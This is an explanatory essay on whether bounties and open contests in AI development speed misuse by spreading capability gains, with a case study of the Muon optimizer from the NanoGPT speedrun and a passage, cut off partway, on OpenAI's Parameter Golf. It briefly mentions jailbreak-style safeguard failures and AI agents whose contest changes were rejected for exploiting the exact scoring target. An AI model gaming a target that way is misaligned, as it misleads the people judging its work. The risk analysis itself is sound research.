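# Bounties and open contributions in AI development, and how to keep capability gains from malicious actors

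## How a public improvement reaches people who would misuse it

AI developers, governments and groups of volunteers regularly ask outsiders to help improve AI systems. Some run contests with a public leaderboard, while others offer prize money or put their code online and accept good changes from anyone. An *open contribution* is an improvement to code, methods or models that an outsider submits and that the public can see and reuse. A *bounty* is a payment offered to anyone who meets a stated condition, such as reporting a flaw or beating a score. Both draw on people the sponsor would never have found by hiring, and the sponsor of a bounty pays only for results. But any result the sponsor publishes for contributors is also available to people who would use it for harm.

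The risk of publishing a result depends on what the sponsor is paying for. People use the words "prize" and "bounty" for payments for three different things. The first is a *capability gain*, a change that lets an AI system do more, or do the same at lower cost, such as a training method that reaches the same score with half the computation. The second is a report of a software flaw, such as a bug in a web server that lets a stranger read other people's files. The third is a report that a safeguard fails, as when someone finds a wording that gets a chatbot to give instructions its developer trained it to refuse. The owner of a web server can fix the bug, after which the report is nearly worthless to an attacker, but no fix can undo a better training method, which stays useful for as long as people train models.

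### Efficiency, and who can afford what

The cost of training a model to a given standard depends on the price of computation and on how much of it the training method needs. *Algorithmic efficiency* is how much performance a training method yields from a given amount of computation, which researchers count in floating-point operations (FLOP) and usually call "compute". Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023), in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*, put price and method into one expression:

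p = f_a(f_h(i))

In this expression, i is the amount an actor spends on training compute, in dollars. The function f_h is hardware price performance, which converts dollars into a number of operations, and f_a is algorithmic efficiency, which converts those operations into p, the performance of the finished model. Performance here means something directly measurable, such as a language model's error in predicting the next word of a text. It is distinct from capability, meaning the problems a model can solve in the world, because a capability may appear rather suddenly while performance improves gradually. The expression also assumes that the actor has enough training data.

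Chips get cheaper and methods get better, so a fixed budget buys a more capable model each year. Pilz and colleagues call this the *performance effect*. Because more money buys more performance in any given year, a level of performance that required last year's budget can be reached this year with a smaller one. More actors can then afford that level, which is the *access effect*. On a graph of performance against spending, both effects are the same shift of the curve, which is a move upwards for a big spender and a move to the left for a small one.

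Training an image classifier to 93% accuracy on ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs, cost over $1,000 in 2017 and about $5 in 2021. Most of the fall came from better image-recognition methods, which halved the compute needed every nine months, a factor of about 40 over four years. The price performance of AI chips doubled roughly every two years, which accounts for another factor of four. Together, the two trends give a 160-fold fall, close to the 200-fold fall in the actual price.

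Pilz and colleagues illustrate how rising efficiency spreads a dangerous capability by imagining a large developer, a mid-sized company and an individual, each with a constant budget. The large developer reaches the capability first. The company follows some time later and the individual later still, by which point the large developer has moved on to something better. There is therefore a period of warning before the capability spreads. During that period, governments can find out what the leading models do, and large developers can use their stronger models for defence, for example by finding and fixing security holes before others can exploit them with weaker models. This approach fails where attack is inherently easier than defence, which Pilz and colleagues fear is true of parts of biotechnology, or where performance hits a ceiling and small actors catch up with large ones.

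In the imagined world every actor gets every improvement, but leading developers have stopped publishing most of theirs. OpenAI described the architecture, data and algorithms of GPT-2 in 2019 but disclosed almost none of this about GPT-4 in 2023. Unpublished advances spread through leaks, parallel discovery and employees who change jobs. A public contest instead gives every reader each method it produces on the same day, usually with working code.

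Not every dangerous capability requires a large budget. AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's protein-structure predictor, took about 10^20 operations to train, a thousandth of what OpenAI used for GPT-3. Compute was never much of an obstacle to training specialised biological models of that size, so a more efficient training method gives misusers little extra help.

### What one published gain is worth in time

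A small calculation gives a sense of scale. Its inputs are chosen for illustration and describe no real actor.

Suppose that training a model with some dangerous capability takes C operations today, and that a would-be misuser can afford only C/G, so that G is the factor by which the budget falls short. Methods improve g-fold a year. After t years the same model takes C/g^t operations, and the misuser can afford it once g^t = G. The wait is therefore

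t = ln G / ln g years.

Now someone publishes a method that cuts the compute by a further factor m. The shortfall drops at once from G to G/m, the wait becomes (ln G − ln m) / ln g, and the misuser has saved ln m / ln g years. With a hundredfold shortfall and a published gain that halves the compute (G = 100, m = 2), the results are these:

| Yearly improvement in methods (g) | Wait without the gain | Time the gain saves |
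|---|---|---|
| 3-fold | 4.2 years | 7.6 months |
| 6-fold | 2.6 years | 4.6 months |
| 20-fold | 1.5 years | 2.8 months |
| 60-fold | 1.1 years | 2.0 months |

The last column does not depend on the shortfall G, so a twofold gain saves a nearly ready misuser as many months as a distant one. Any single gain saves less time when the field moves faster, since the misuser would soon have had something as good. Cheaper hardware also reduces the saving. If the number of operations the misuser can buy with the same money also doubles every two years, the wait in the top row falls from 4.2 years to about 3.2, and the saving falls from 7.6 months to just under six.

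The formula can overstate how much time the gain itself saves, because it adds the gain to a trend that already consists of similar gains. If another group would have published the same method a year later, a misuser with four years to wait would catch up on the same day either way. The full 7.6 months applies only if nobody else would have published the method before the misuser caught up, which is unlikely for most contest entries but more plausible for a rare, original idea. The formula can also understate the effect, because it leaves out any further work that the published method prompts.

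*The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge* (Shevlane and Dafoe, 2020) accepts that it matters whether attackers could discover something for themselves. But it argues that a sponsor should not count "another group will publish it soon" as a reason to publish, since every group can say this of every other. Researchers should instead ask which decision the whole field should take. By the table's rough estimates, one contest can give a misuser a capability at most a few months sooner. If the habits of the entire field decided whether outsiders saw methods improve sixfold or threefold a year, the difference would be more than a year and a half.

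### Estimates of the yearly improvement

Researchers do not know g well. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, an essay revised in February 2026, lists three older estimates that agree on about three- to fourfold a year. Newer estimates are higher and much less certain.

*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) uses test scores to estimate how quickly better methods reduce the compute needed for a given capability. The team, from Google DeepMind and Epoch AI, a research organisation that collects data on AI trends, placed 179 models on a single capability scale using their results on 38 benchmarks. They assumed that a model's capability C depends on its training compute F as C = k ln F + b, where k is how much capability extra compute brings and b is the quality of the methods. They estimated k from three families of Meta's Llama models, because models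 within a family share a recipe and differ only in size, and got an average of 0.168. Among the most capable models, b rose by 0.297 a year. A developer could therefore lower ln F by 0.297/0.168, or about 1.77, each year and keep the same capability, which means dividing the compute by e^1.77, or about six.

Estimates of k vary widely. The Llama 2 family alone gives an improvement of fourfold a year and the Llama 3.1 family twentyfold. With statistical error included, the range runs from no progress to fiftyfold. When Ho and colleagues instead followed the models with the best methods at each date, whether or not they were the most capable, the central estimate rose to ninefold, with a range of 3 to 40. They also had to assume that methods improve at the same rate at every scale. If large training runs benefit more than small ones, a contest record set on a small model is a poor guide to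 how much the same method would help a frontier developer.

For proliferation, the more relevant quantity is how quickly the compute needed to reach a capability falls once some developer has reached it. *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), from the technical governance team of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), estimates this rate. For each of about a dozen capability levels, it identifies the models from 2023 to 2025 that reached the level with less compute than any earlier model, and fits a trend line to them. The median trend was a 16-fold fall in compute per year, and an average using weights the author chose was about 60-fold. Catch-up may be faster than progress at the frontier because followers know that the capability is achievable and can train on text written by a stronger model.

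Even so, 60 is probably too high. The estimates range from about twofold a year at one level to almost 30,000-fold at another. In the comments under the full text of MIRI's post, a critic pointed out that later models are more likely to have been trained with the benchmarks in mind, or to have seen the questions. Many later models also reason at length before they answer, which moves some of the computation from training to use, where the method does not count it. The critic still agreed that threefold was too low for catch-up, and made a forecast for the following year that works out to roughly 13-fold. The post's author expected 20-fold overall, with an 80% interval from 2 to 200.

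It is also unclear what the improvement consists of. According to Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, relaxing some of the statistical assumptions can change an estimate by close to a factor of ten, and better training data may account for most of what people have called algorithmic progress. If that is right, a contest that fixes the data and rewards better training code adds to the smaller part of g. For the table, any g from 3 to 20 is defensible, and the rows in that range give similar results. A hundredfold shortfall lasts between one and a half and a little over four years, and one published doubling of efficiency shortens that by some months.

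### The route through someone else's model

A criminal gang that reads about a better training method can rarely use it. GPT-3 cost OpenAI at least $4.6 million in compute, and GPT-4 reportedly cost up to $100 million. A fraud ring could not afford even half of such a bill, and the engineering is hard even for people who have the money. The improvement is more likely to reach misusers through a capable developer who uses the published method to train a better model, then releases it as an *open-weight model*, one whose trained parameters anyone can download, run and modify. Misusers can then use the model without knowing the method. Muon, a rule for updating a model's parameters during training that came out of a volunteer speed contest, is the sort of gain that can spread this way. Thieves can also steal a model's weights, and a rival can imitate a model by training on its answers, but downloading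 an openly released model is easier and involves no crime.

A developer also cannot take back a model's weights after releasing them. If it offers the model only through its own servers, it can refuse a user, add a filter or switch the model off. Once the weights are public, it can do none of this, and users can remove the model's safeguards. Pilz and colleagues call the result irreversible proliferation. The UK's AI Security Institute describes "a persistent and irreversible risk of misuse", as reported in The Decoder's *Open-weight models now match frontier cyber performance from just four months ago* (2026).

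The time this route takes depends on how far open-weight developers trail the leaders. *Open models lag state-of-the-art closed models by 4 months* (Edwards and Emberson, Epoch AI, 2026) found an average gap of four months between 1 January and 28 May 2026. For each day in that period, it took the best open-weight model available and found the last date on which the best model of any kind was not significantly better. The average gap is six months if the open model must score strictly higher. An earlier Epoch AI estimate, for January 2023 to October 2025, was three months.

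The true lag is probably longer. Open-weight models tend to do worse on tests whose questions are secret, which suggests that their developers tune them more closely to public tests. The leading companies also do not always release their best models. *How far behind are open models* (2026), by the team that runs the WeirdML benchmark, covers 17 benchmarks and finds a lag of four to six months on those with public questions and eight to ten months on those with private questions. The private figure could be somewhat inflated, since testers who want to keep their questions secret often run open models through outside hosting firms, and faulty hosting can lower the scores.

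Someone who downloads an open model's weights also needs the hardware to run them. In September 2026, a report by Mozilla, the nonprofit behind the Firefox browser and an advocate of open models, put open models' lag at about 4.4 months. Tom's Hardware's *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind* (2026) gives the report's hardware figures. The weights of Kimi K3, one of the strongest open models, fill about 1.56 terabytes, and Mozilla's configuration for serving it lists 64 or more accelerator chips. A misuser who wants the strongest open model therefore has to rent hardware or go through a hosting company, and either one leaves a record. The best open model that fits on a single graphics processor scored 23 points below the top of the index that Mozilla used, so an individual with a good desktop computer is more than four months behind.

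Because open-weight developers lag behind the leading companies, a published gain might do one of two kinds of harm. If the method is new to everyone, both groups adopt it. Dangerous capabilities then arrive sooner in both places, and the warning period between them stays about the same length. If the leading companies had already found the method and kept it to themselves, publication helps only the followers and shortens the warning period. An outside sponsor cannot know which case applies.

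Defenders also use open-weight models. In 2026, attackers broke into Hugging Face, which hosts much of the world's open AI code. The company asked closed frontier models for help, but their safeguards blocked the requests. It instead defended itself with GLM, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Zhipu AI, according to a 2026 report by the Japanese trade site @IT.

### When publication favours the attacker

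The Hugging Face case shows why counting attackers is not enough, and Shevlane and Dafoe's framework weighs both sides. For attackers, they ask whether these people would have gained the knowledge anyway, by working it out or sharing it among themselves, and whether they can use it. A state intelligence service may need no help from a published paper, and a petty fraudster may be unable to follow one. Publication most helps the attackers in between, in a "Goldilocks zone" where they are skilled enough to apply a finding but could not have made it themselves.

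What a researcher releases determines who benefits. A new idea helps strong teams that had just missed it. Code helps weaker teams, since the strong ones could have rebuilt it from the paper. Trained weights help people who can't afford a training run. A winning entry in a training contest consists of an idea and some code, so it helps competent developers somewhat behind the frontier. When one of those developers releases weights, they act as a middleman, passing the improvement on to a much larger group of far less skilled people.

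Under the framework, the same questions apply to defenders, along with some others. These include whether defenders would have had the knowledge anyway, how many people will work on a solution once they hear of the problem, whether a good solution exists, and what it would cost to put in place everywhere. In 2019, when OpenAI held back the larger versions of GPT-2 for fear of machine-written disinformation, several researchers argued that openness was safer. A team at the University of Washington released Grover, a generator of fake news articles, arguing that malicious actors could easily build their own and that defenders needed something to study. Two master's students at Brown University rebuilt GPT-2 and published their version to show that holding the model back was futile.

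Shevlane and Dafoe traced these arguments to computer security, where they often hold, but doubted that they carry over to AI, because many misuses of AI exploit ordinary social habits. In their example, criminals cloned a chief executive's voice and used it over the telephone. People recognise each other by voice, and a software update cannot change that. Automatic detection also helps less than one might hope. When the Grover team discarded every article that its own detector caught, the remaining articles were harder to spot. Shevlane and Dafoe tentatively concluded that, in a significant share of cases, publishing AI research helps misuse more than it helps prevent it, and that this happens more often than in computer security.

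Their conclusion is narrower than it may seem. They weighed only how publication affects deliberate misuse, not its other benefits, such as economic growth and outside scrutiny of laboratories, so a negative balance is not by itself a reason for secrecy. They also had text generators in mind, whereas a general gain in training efficiency improves both spam generators and spam filters. Whether attackers or defenders benefit more will differ between fields such as network security and toxin design.

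### Why a patch works for a flaw and not for a method

The availability of a fix is the part of the framework that best separates one bounty from another. A software flaw is a mistake in a particular program. The vendor can often correct it within weeks, which removes the problem completely, and automatic updates deliver the fix to most users. Attackers also had a fair chance of finding the flaw themselves, so keeping it secret protects users less than it seems to. *Coordinated disclosure* relies on these conditions. The finder reports the flaw privately to those who can fix it, then publishes the details after a fix or a deadline. By then, the flaw has mostly been fixed.

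The case for publishing a flaw, even an ordinary one, is weaker when there is no easy fix. In 2003 the security researcher Matt Blaze published a way to work out a building's master key from any key that opened one of its doors. He said the only full solution was to give up master keys. Locksmiths called him irresponsible. He had followed the customs of computer security, where a patch can reach everyone overnight, but locks can't be updated that way.

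A better training method differs even more from the software case, because it exploits no mistake that defenders could correct. It stays useful to a misuser after defenders learn of it, until a better method replaces it. If that one is public too, the misuser's supplier switches to it. Defenders can only guard against particular uses, by repairing the software that stronger models would attack, screening DNA orders for dangerous sequences, or teaching accounts departments to confirm payment requests by phone. Each of these measures costs money, covers one kind of harm and leaves the method as useful as before.

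A report that a safeguard fails can help the developer fix it or help others exploit it. If the model runs on its developer's servers, the developer can retrain it or add a filter, much like patching a software flaw, although a fix that blocks one wording of a prompt may not block another. If the weights are already public, the developer cannot correct the copies that people have downloaded.

An *embargo* is an agreed period during which a finding is not published. For a flaw, it naturally ends when the patch is ready. A training method has no vendor to warn and no patch to wait for, so its embargo has no natural end. Withholding the method for six months gains six months, which is worthwhile only if defenders use the time. That may require giving some of them the method before the public has it.

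## The NanoGPT speedrun and the Muon optimizer

The NanoGPT speedrun is a public contest to train a small language model as fast as possible. Keller Jordan, a machine-learning researcher, started it in May 2024. It pays no bounty, but successful entrants are credited in a list of records, and their code is public. The Muon optimizer, which began as one of those record entries, is among the clearest cases of an open contribution later used to help train large commercial models.

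### The contest and its records

Entrants train a model with 124 million parameters, the size of the smallest GPT-2, on eight Nvidia H100 chips. The clock stops when the model's loss on held-out text from FineWeb, a public collection of web pages, falls to 3.28. The loss is the average of −ln p, where p is the probability the model gave to the correct next token (a word or piece of a word). At a loss of 3.28, the model typically gives the correct token a probability of about one in 27.

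The hardware, data and target stay fixed, and contestants may change almost everything else. They propose new code in public, the maintainer checks the timing, and the new version becomes the starting point for the next attempt. Because run times vary between machines, contestants first rerun the current record and claim only the time saved relative to that rerun.

METR, a nonprofit that measures what AI agents can do, analysed the contest's history in April 2026. From May 2024 to March 2026, 36 contributors set 77 records and cut the training time from 45 minutes to 1.43 minutes, a 31-fold speedup. A METR researcher used Anthropic's coding agent Claude Code to help sort the records by how deep each idea was and where it came from, so the categories partly reflect one person's judgement.

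Most of the speedup came from fairly ordinary work. Records that METR rated shallow or moderate, set by changes such as upgrading a software library or adapting a known schedule, gave a combined speedup of about 21-fold, out of 31-fold overall. Because these factors multiply, deep ideas and breakthroughs contributed only about 1.5-fold more. Ideas that contestants imported unchanged from papers or libraries gave 6.7-fold, adapted ideas 3.0-fold, and ideas invented in the contest 1.6-fold. Muon was the only invention among the first 20 records, but a third of the later records were inventions. An outside developer who already followed the research literature would therefore have learned little from the early records, apart from Muon.

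METR gave four reasons to be cautious about using this history to judge how fast AI agents could speed up AI research. Agents may have seen the ideas in their training data. The list includes only attempts that worked. Training a model of 124 million parameters may have little in common with training one a thousand times larger. And pretraining, the long first phase in which a model learns to predict text, is only one part of AI development. For proliferation, the difference in scale matters most, because a trick that works only on tiny models is no use to a malicious actor.

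### How Muon works

An optimizer is the rule that changes a model's parameters after each batch of training text. AdamW was the standard optimizer for years. It treats each parameter as a separate number, keeping a running average of its gradient (the direction in which the loss rises fastest) and another of the gradient's square, then dividing the first average by the square root of the second.

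Most of a language model's parameters, however, sit in matrices that transform one list of numbers into another, and Muon updates each matrix as a whole. Liu, Su and colleagues (2025), in *Muon is Scalable for LLM Training*, a report from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, give the rule in three steps:

M_t = μM_{t−1} + G_t

O_t = UVᵀ, where M_t = UΣVᵀ

W_t = W_{t−1} − ηO_t

In the first step, the optimizer multiplies the running sum of earlier gradients by μ, usually 0.95, and adds the new gradient G_t to get the momentum matrix M_t. Any matrix can be split into a rotation, a stretch along perpendicular directions and another rotation. Σ holds the amounts of stretch, called singular values. The second step, orthogonalization, discards Σ and keeps the rotations, so every direction in the update gets the same strength. In the third step, the optimizer multiplies the result by the step size η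 and subtracts it from the weights W.

Computing U and V exactly at every step would be slow. Muon instead uses a Newton–Schulz iteration, which needs only matrix multiplication, an operation AI chips do very fast. It scales M_t down to a matrix X and then repeats

X ← aX + b(XXᵀ)X + c(XXᵀ)²X

five times, with a = 3.4445, b = −4.7750 and c = 2.0315. Each pass changes every singular value x to ax + bx³ + cx⁵ and leaves the directions alone. Starting values of 0.5, 0.1 and 0.01 come out after five passes at about 0.77, 0.71 and 0.70. A fiftyfold difference in strength has nearly disappeared, which is close enough for training.

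The usual explanation for why this saves computation is that a few strong directions dominate the raw momentum, so a model that follows it keeps relearning common patterns and learns rare ones slowly. Evening out the strengths lets each step also make progress in the weak directions, so the model needs fewer steps to reach a given loss. Liu and colleagues found some support for this in the trained weights, where Muon had spread the singular values more evenly than AdamW had in over 90% of the matrices. The extra arithmetic adds little time, since the optimizer usually takes 1% to 3% of each training step. Muon also stores one running average per parameter, while AdamW stores two.

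### From a volunteer's record to open-weight models

Muon was first used in the contest's third record, in October 2024. Jordan published the code and a blog post but no formal paper, because he did not believe that good-looking results in a paper showed whether an optimizer worked. He said "I only trust speedruns," according to *Muon in Modded NanoGPT* (2025) by Varun Srivastava, a contestant who publishes as varunneal.

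At that point nobody had shown that Muon would help with a large model. When Moonshot first trained bigger models on more text, Muon's gains shrank, and some weights grew so large that they approached the limits of what the chips' number format could represent accurately. Liu and colleagues added weight decay, a standard technique that shrinks all weights slightly at each step, and rescaled each matrix's update according to its shape. In February 2025 they published both changes, code for running Muon across many chips, and a model called Moonlight. Moonshot trained Moonlight on 5.7 trillion tokens. The model has 16 billion parameters and uses about 3 billion of them for any one token.

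Moonshot then used a variant of Muon for Kimi K2, an open-weight model it released in July 2025. Zhipu AI also used Muon for GLM-4.5, an open-weight model released the same month. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) reports that GLM-5 and DeepSeek-V4, both from 2026, used it too. The volunteer's record became a tested method for large models within four months, and five months later that method had produced weights that anyone could download.

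Each release made Muon easier to use and opened it to more developers. Jordan's code ran on eight chips. Moonshot's version split the work across a cluster, and NVIDIA later built Muon into Megatron, its software for large training runs, where it trains Kimi K2's architecture only very slightly slower than AdamW does. Developers can now use Muon without understanding orthogonalization, although they still need the money for a large training run.

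The leading closed developers do not publish their optimizers, so no comparable record exists for them. If one of them had an optimizer similar to Muon before October 2024, the contest helped only the developers that were catching up.

### How much computation Muon saves

Moonshot estimates, from models with 0.4 to 1.5 billion parameters, that Muon needs about 52% of the compute AdamW needs, a gain of m = 1.9 in the waiting-time formula. Liu and colleagues searched for good AdamW settings, reused them for Muon, and fitted loss against compute C for each optimizer, getting 2.506 × C^−0.052 for Muon and 2.608 × C^−0.054 for AdamW. The exponents differ slightly in AdamW's favour, which implies that Muon's lead shrinks as training runs grow, but they are rounded too coarsely to tell how fast. Another paper, also called *Muon* (2025), reports a nearly identical saving, 48% to 52% of AdamW's compute.

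Other comparisons found much smaller speedups. In *Practical Efficiency of Muon for Pretraining* (2025), the company Essential AI reports that Muon needs 10% to 15% fewer tokens than AdamW in models with 100 million to 4 billion parameters. *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them* (Wen, Hall and colleagues, 2025) compared AdamW with ten newer optimizers, tuning each one separately and judging them only at the end of training. Changing the learning rate alone in a widely copied AdamW recipe made training up to twice as fast, as large a speedup as many new optimizers were claimed to offer. Against a well-tuned AdamW, the best optimizers, including Muon, trained models up to 1.4 times as fast at 0.1 billion parameters but only about 1.1 times as fast at 1.2 billion. A curve fitted to these results predicted that Muon would do slightly worse than AdamW at 7 billion.

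Moonshot tuned its AdamW baseline, so poor tuning alone does not explain the disagreement. But Moonshot fitted its curves at only one ratio of data to model size, and its large direct comparison, between two 16-billion-parameter models, stopped partway through training. In that comparison, Muon scored 37.2 against AdamW's 29.3 on HumanEval, a programming test, and 60.4 against 60.2 on MMLU, a test of general knowledge. Wen and colleagues warn against comparing optimizers mid-training, because the ranking can flip as the learning rate falls towards the end.

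The prediction for 7 billion parameters now looks too pessimistic. In *SOAP, Muon, and Beyond*, Khona, Vavre and colleagues (2026) trained models at NVIDIA with up to 72 billion parameters, 8 billion of them active for each token, and found that Muon generally matched or beat AdamW. On the 72-billion-parameter model, Muon averaged 63.5 on programming tests to AdamW's 59.0, but 80.8 on mathematics to AdamW's 84.0. Muon's lead was clearest with very large batches, of up to 100 million tokens between updates, where AdamW's performance dropped. Large batches let a developer spread the work over more chips and finish sooner, which helps a company with thousands of chips but not someone with a few dozen.

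Muon may also be less useful for models that other people will adapt. Li, Gai and colleagues (2026), in *Pretraining Data Scale Reverses the Muon-AdamW Fine-Tuning Gap*, trained nearly 600 small models and then fine-tuned them (trained them further on a narrow task). Muon produced the lower loss before fine-tuning, but with enough pretraining data, the AdamW models learned the new task better and forgot less. The switch came at 320 tokens per parameter for models with 30 million parameters and at only 10 for those with 600 million. Moonshot had found the opposite in a smaller test on a much larger model, where using Muon for both pretraining and fine-tuning gave the best scores. If Li and colleagues' result holds at scale, malicious actors would gain slightly less from a Muon-trained model, since fine-tuning is a common way to adapt an open-weight model to a new purpose.

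The waiting-time formula turns each estimate of m into the time saved by a misuser who is short of compute, ln m / ln g, where g is the yearly improvement in methods:

| Estimate of Muon's gain | g = 3 | g = 6 | g = 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.9-fold (Moonshot's fit) | 7.1 months | 4.4 months | 2.6 months |
| 1.4-fold (independent test, 0.1 billion parameters) | 3.7 months | 2.3 months | 1.3 months |
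| 1.1-fold (independent test, 1.2 billion parameters) | 1.0 month | 0.6 months | 0.4 months |

At frontier scale, Muon's effect seems most likely to fall between the bottom two rows. Several developers have kept Muon in expensive runs, which suggests it gives them some benefit. Part of that benefit may be stability with large batches, which this formula leaves out. So Muon, one of the contest's best ideas, probably let an actor who could use it reach a given capability between two weeks and four months sooner.

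Even that assumes nobody else would have found the method in time, which is doubtful. Shampoo, an optimizer from 2018, also treats weights as matrices. Khona and colleagues point out that without its running averages, Shampoo's update is the same as Muon's. SOAP, a descendant of Shampoo, performs about as well as Muon in both independent comparisons. Without the speedrun, developers would probably have found another way to get a similar gain, perhaps a year later.

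### What a reader gets from a published record

Publishing an idea saves others the work of finding it. In July 2026, METR estimated the work behind the speedrun by interviewing two prolific contestants and asking a language model to judge every entry from its code. An imported idea took about two hours of labour for each 1% cut in training time, and an invented one took roughly eight times as much. The comparison is skewed in favour of imports because many of them came early, when easy gains were still available. The language model's estimates also matched the contestants' own only weakly. Even so, the difference is large enough to suggest that reading about a method takes much less work than inventing it.

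An inventor spends most of their time on ideas that fail. For one record, a contestant tried about 30 ideas over three days before one worked. A reader of the published record can skip the failed ones. In another case, a contestant changed one line of code to add cautious weight decay, a refinement other researchers had published in a paper, and had a 1.3% improvement after about five hours.

That contestant was an expert, whereas the Automated LLM Speedrunning Benchmark (2025) tests how much AI agents can do with a description. Its 19 tasks come from the early records. In each, an agent starts with the code of one record and tries to match the speed of the next. The agent may get no help, or a hint in the form of pseudocode, a description in words or a text resembling a short paper. The score is the share of the human speedup that the agent recovers. The agents of the time struggled to reproduce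 known improvements even from detailed hints, so withholding the code while publishing the idea would have been a real obstacle for them.

Restricting access to the speedrun records would be a weaker safeguard now, partly because newer models have memorized them. When METR asked Claude Opus 4.7 and 4.8 about the speedrun, both could name specific past records. In a run that started from a November 2024 record, Opus 4.7 said it would apply "known speedrun improvements" and did so. Even if the public repository were deleted, a person who has never heard of the contest could get its methods by asking a commercial model for faster training code.

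### Agents that find improvements themselves

If AI agents can discover training improvements, a laboratory that keeps one secret delays others for less time. Four speedrun records up to March 2026 credit an AI agent alongside a human. One of these agents noticed that the compiled code had been ignoring a setting, a bug people had missed for months. METR rated none of the four records as deep, but they looked similar to the human records of the same period. METR also cites autoresearch, a project in which an agent sped up nanochat, a small public codebase for training chatbots.

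For its July 2026 study, METR gave six models five days and up to $10,000 each in computing and model fees to improve on a record from March 2026. It then reran the models' solutions many times to filter out lucky results. GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 found no real improvement. GPT-5.5 cut training time by about 1%, and Opus 4.8 by about 1.5%. The contest's maintainer judged around 70% of their changes good enough to accept, though he described them as "mostly fiddling with knobs". He rejected several because they only exploited the contest's exact target, for example by freezing part of the model just before it reached that target.

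METR compares this with about $2,500 of human labour for each 1% improvement, or 16 hours at $150 an hour. An agent's *expenditure horizon* is the budget at which it and a human would achieve the same improvement. The agent would achieve more on a smaller budget, and the human more on a larger one. The horizon was $3,300 for Opus 4.8 and $2,300 for GPT-5.5, but it depends heavily on the estimate of human cost. If a 1% improvement takes $1,000 of human labour, both horizons fall below $200, while at $10,000 they rise to $14,400 and $9,400.

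Judging by the human figure alone, secrecy seems to offer limited protection for small gains. At $2,500 per 1%, halving the training time would take 69 small steps and cost about $170,000. A rival could therefore match a laboratory's secret twofold gain for a small fraction of the cost of a large training run if the steps also worked on large models, but many would not. Some speedrun improvements suit only one chip, one model size or one target loss, and testing each step on a large model would cost far more than the labour.

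Original ideas are harder to replace. Prime Intellect's *Autonomous AI research for nanogpt speedrun* (2026) describes a larger experiment on a separate track of the contest, where entrants may change little besides the optimizer and must reach the target in as few steps as possible. Prime Intellect, which also sponsors human contestants, let two agents work for about two weeks, during which they made about 10,000 runs and used about 14,000 chip-hours. The better agent reached the target in 2,930 steps, 2% fewer than the human record of 2,990.

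Both agents relied heavily on public human work. Claude Code's winning solution combined methods that contestants had posted in the previous weeks, including a variant called Contra-Muon, which Claude Code found only because Prime Intellect had restarted the agent. When Prime Intellect required every idea to be new, neither agent could improve on the baseline. Prime Intellect's staff also intervened about 100 times, though mostly to check progress.

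This evidence suggests that keeping routine tuning secret has lost most of its value, because an agent can repeat the work for a few thousand dollars. Secrecy is still more useful for an idea like Muon, which no agent in these experiments came close to producing. Publishing such an idea may also matter more than it used to, because agents can now build variants of it immediately. This difference between tuning and invention may not last, because models are improving quickly. Neither experiment shows what a well-funded laboratory could do with its own agents.

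### Whether anyone could have held Muon back

If the speedrun had asked a reviewer to check each record for risk before publication, the reviewer looking at Muon in October 2024 would have seen a volunteer's faster way to train a very small model, with no evidence that it worked on a large one. Many other methods looked just as promising. Wen and colleagues list ten optimizers whose inventors claimed speedups over AdamW, and nine of those claimed speedups were at least twofold. A reviewer who held back every claim of that size would have blocked a good deal of harmless research to catch Muon.

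Delaying publication of every record would have avoided having to choose which ones to delay, but it would have damaged the contest. Contestants set a record every nine days on average, each starting from the previous record's code. With a six-month embargo, they would have been working from code about 20 records old. Sharing new records only among contestants would have kept the contest going, but anyone could become a contestant, so the organisers would have had to start vetting them.

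An embargo would also have given limited protection, because in the waiting-time formula it matters only for an actor who would have caught up before it ended. If we use Moonshot's generous estimate of the gain and assume that methods improve sixfold a year, a six-month embargo would have delayed only actors whose budget was already within a factor of about five of what they needed, and by at most 4.4 months.

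By February 2025 there was much more evidence. Moonshot knew that Muon worked on a model with 16 billion parameters and which changes had made it work. A review at that point could have considered separately whether to publish the method, the code and the weights. But the decision belonged to Moonshot, which wanted other developers to use its work, and the contest's organisers had no say. The original record was also already public, so another well-funded team could have repeated the scaling work.

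A rule the speedrun could realistically have adopted would therefore have done little good. A check would have been more useful at the large developer that first showed the method worked at scale, though even there a delay would have gained only weeks or months.

The harm that such a check might have prevented is so far hypothetical. Developers' reports and later studies document Muon's spread to open-weight models, but none connects it to a case of misuse.

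## Open and closed contests: OpenAI's Parameter Golf and the UK evaluation bounty

The NanoGPT speedrun began as a volunteer project, and its code was public from the start. A sponsor who funds a contest can decide in advance who may take part and who may see the results. In spring 2026, OpenAI ran Parameter Golf, a contest modelled on the speedrun, in which every entry was public. In late 2024, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) had offered a bounty for tests of dangerous AI capabilities. Its staff reviewed each proposal, then paid the best applicants to build the tests they had proposed.

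### The task and the rewards

Parameter Golf ran from 18 March to 30 April 2026. Entrants competed to train the language model with the lowest loss in at most ten minutes on eight H100 chips. The model's weights and training code together had to fit into 16 megabytes. The smallest GPT-2, which is the size of model used in the speedrun, takes up about 250 megabytes at 16 bits per parameter. Speedrun entrants compete to reach a fixed loss in the shortest time.

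OpenAI measured the loss in bits per byte (BPB) on text from FineWeb that the models were not supposed to have seen:

BPB = −Σ log₂ p_t / B

Here p_t is the probability the model gave to the correct token at position t, and B is the number of bytes in the text. Dividing by bytes instead of tokens allows a fair comparison between models that split text into tokens differently. A model that gives all 256 possible bytes equal probability scores 8. OpenAI's baseline scored 1.2244, which amounts to giving each correct byte a typical probability of 43%.

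Contestants entered by opening a pull request, a public proposal to change a shared code repository on GitHub. Each pull request had to include the weights, the code, a training log and a short explanation of the method.

Parameter Golf had no cash prize. It offered $1 million in computing credits from Runpod, a company that rents out AI chips, and a chance of a job. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI turns model compression into a talent hunt*, top performers might get interviews for a few early-career research jobs that OpenAI wanted to fill that June, and the company was also considering students and winners of academic Olympiads. The chance of a job was not quite a bounty either, because OpenAI didn't promise anyone an interview for reaching a particular score.

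### Who could enter and who could read

OpenAI's contest terms limited entry to adults living in countries where the company offers its API. They excluded residents of Argentina, Brazil, Cuba, Iran, North Korea and the sanctioned territories of Ukraine, and anyone on a sanctions or export-control list, such as the US Commerce Department's Entity List.

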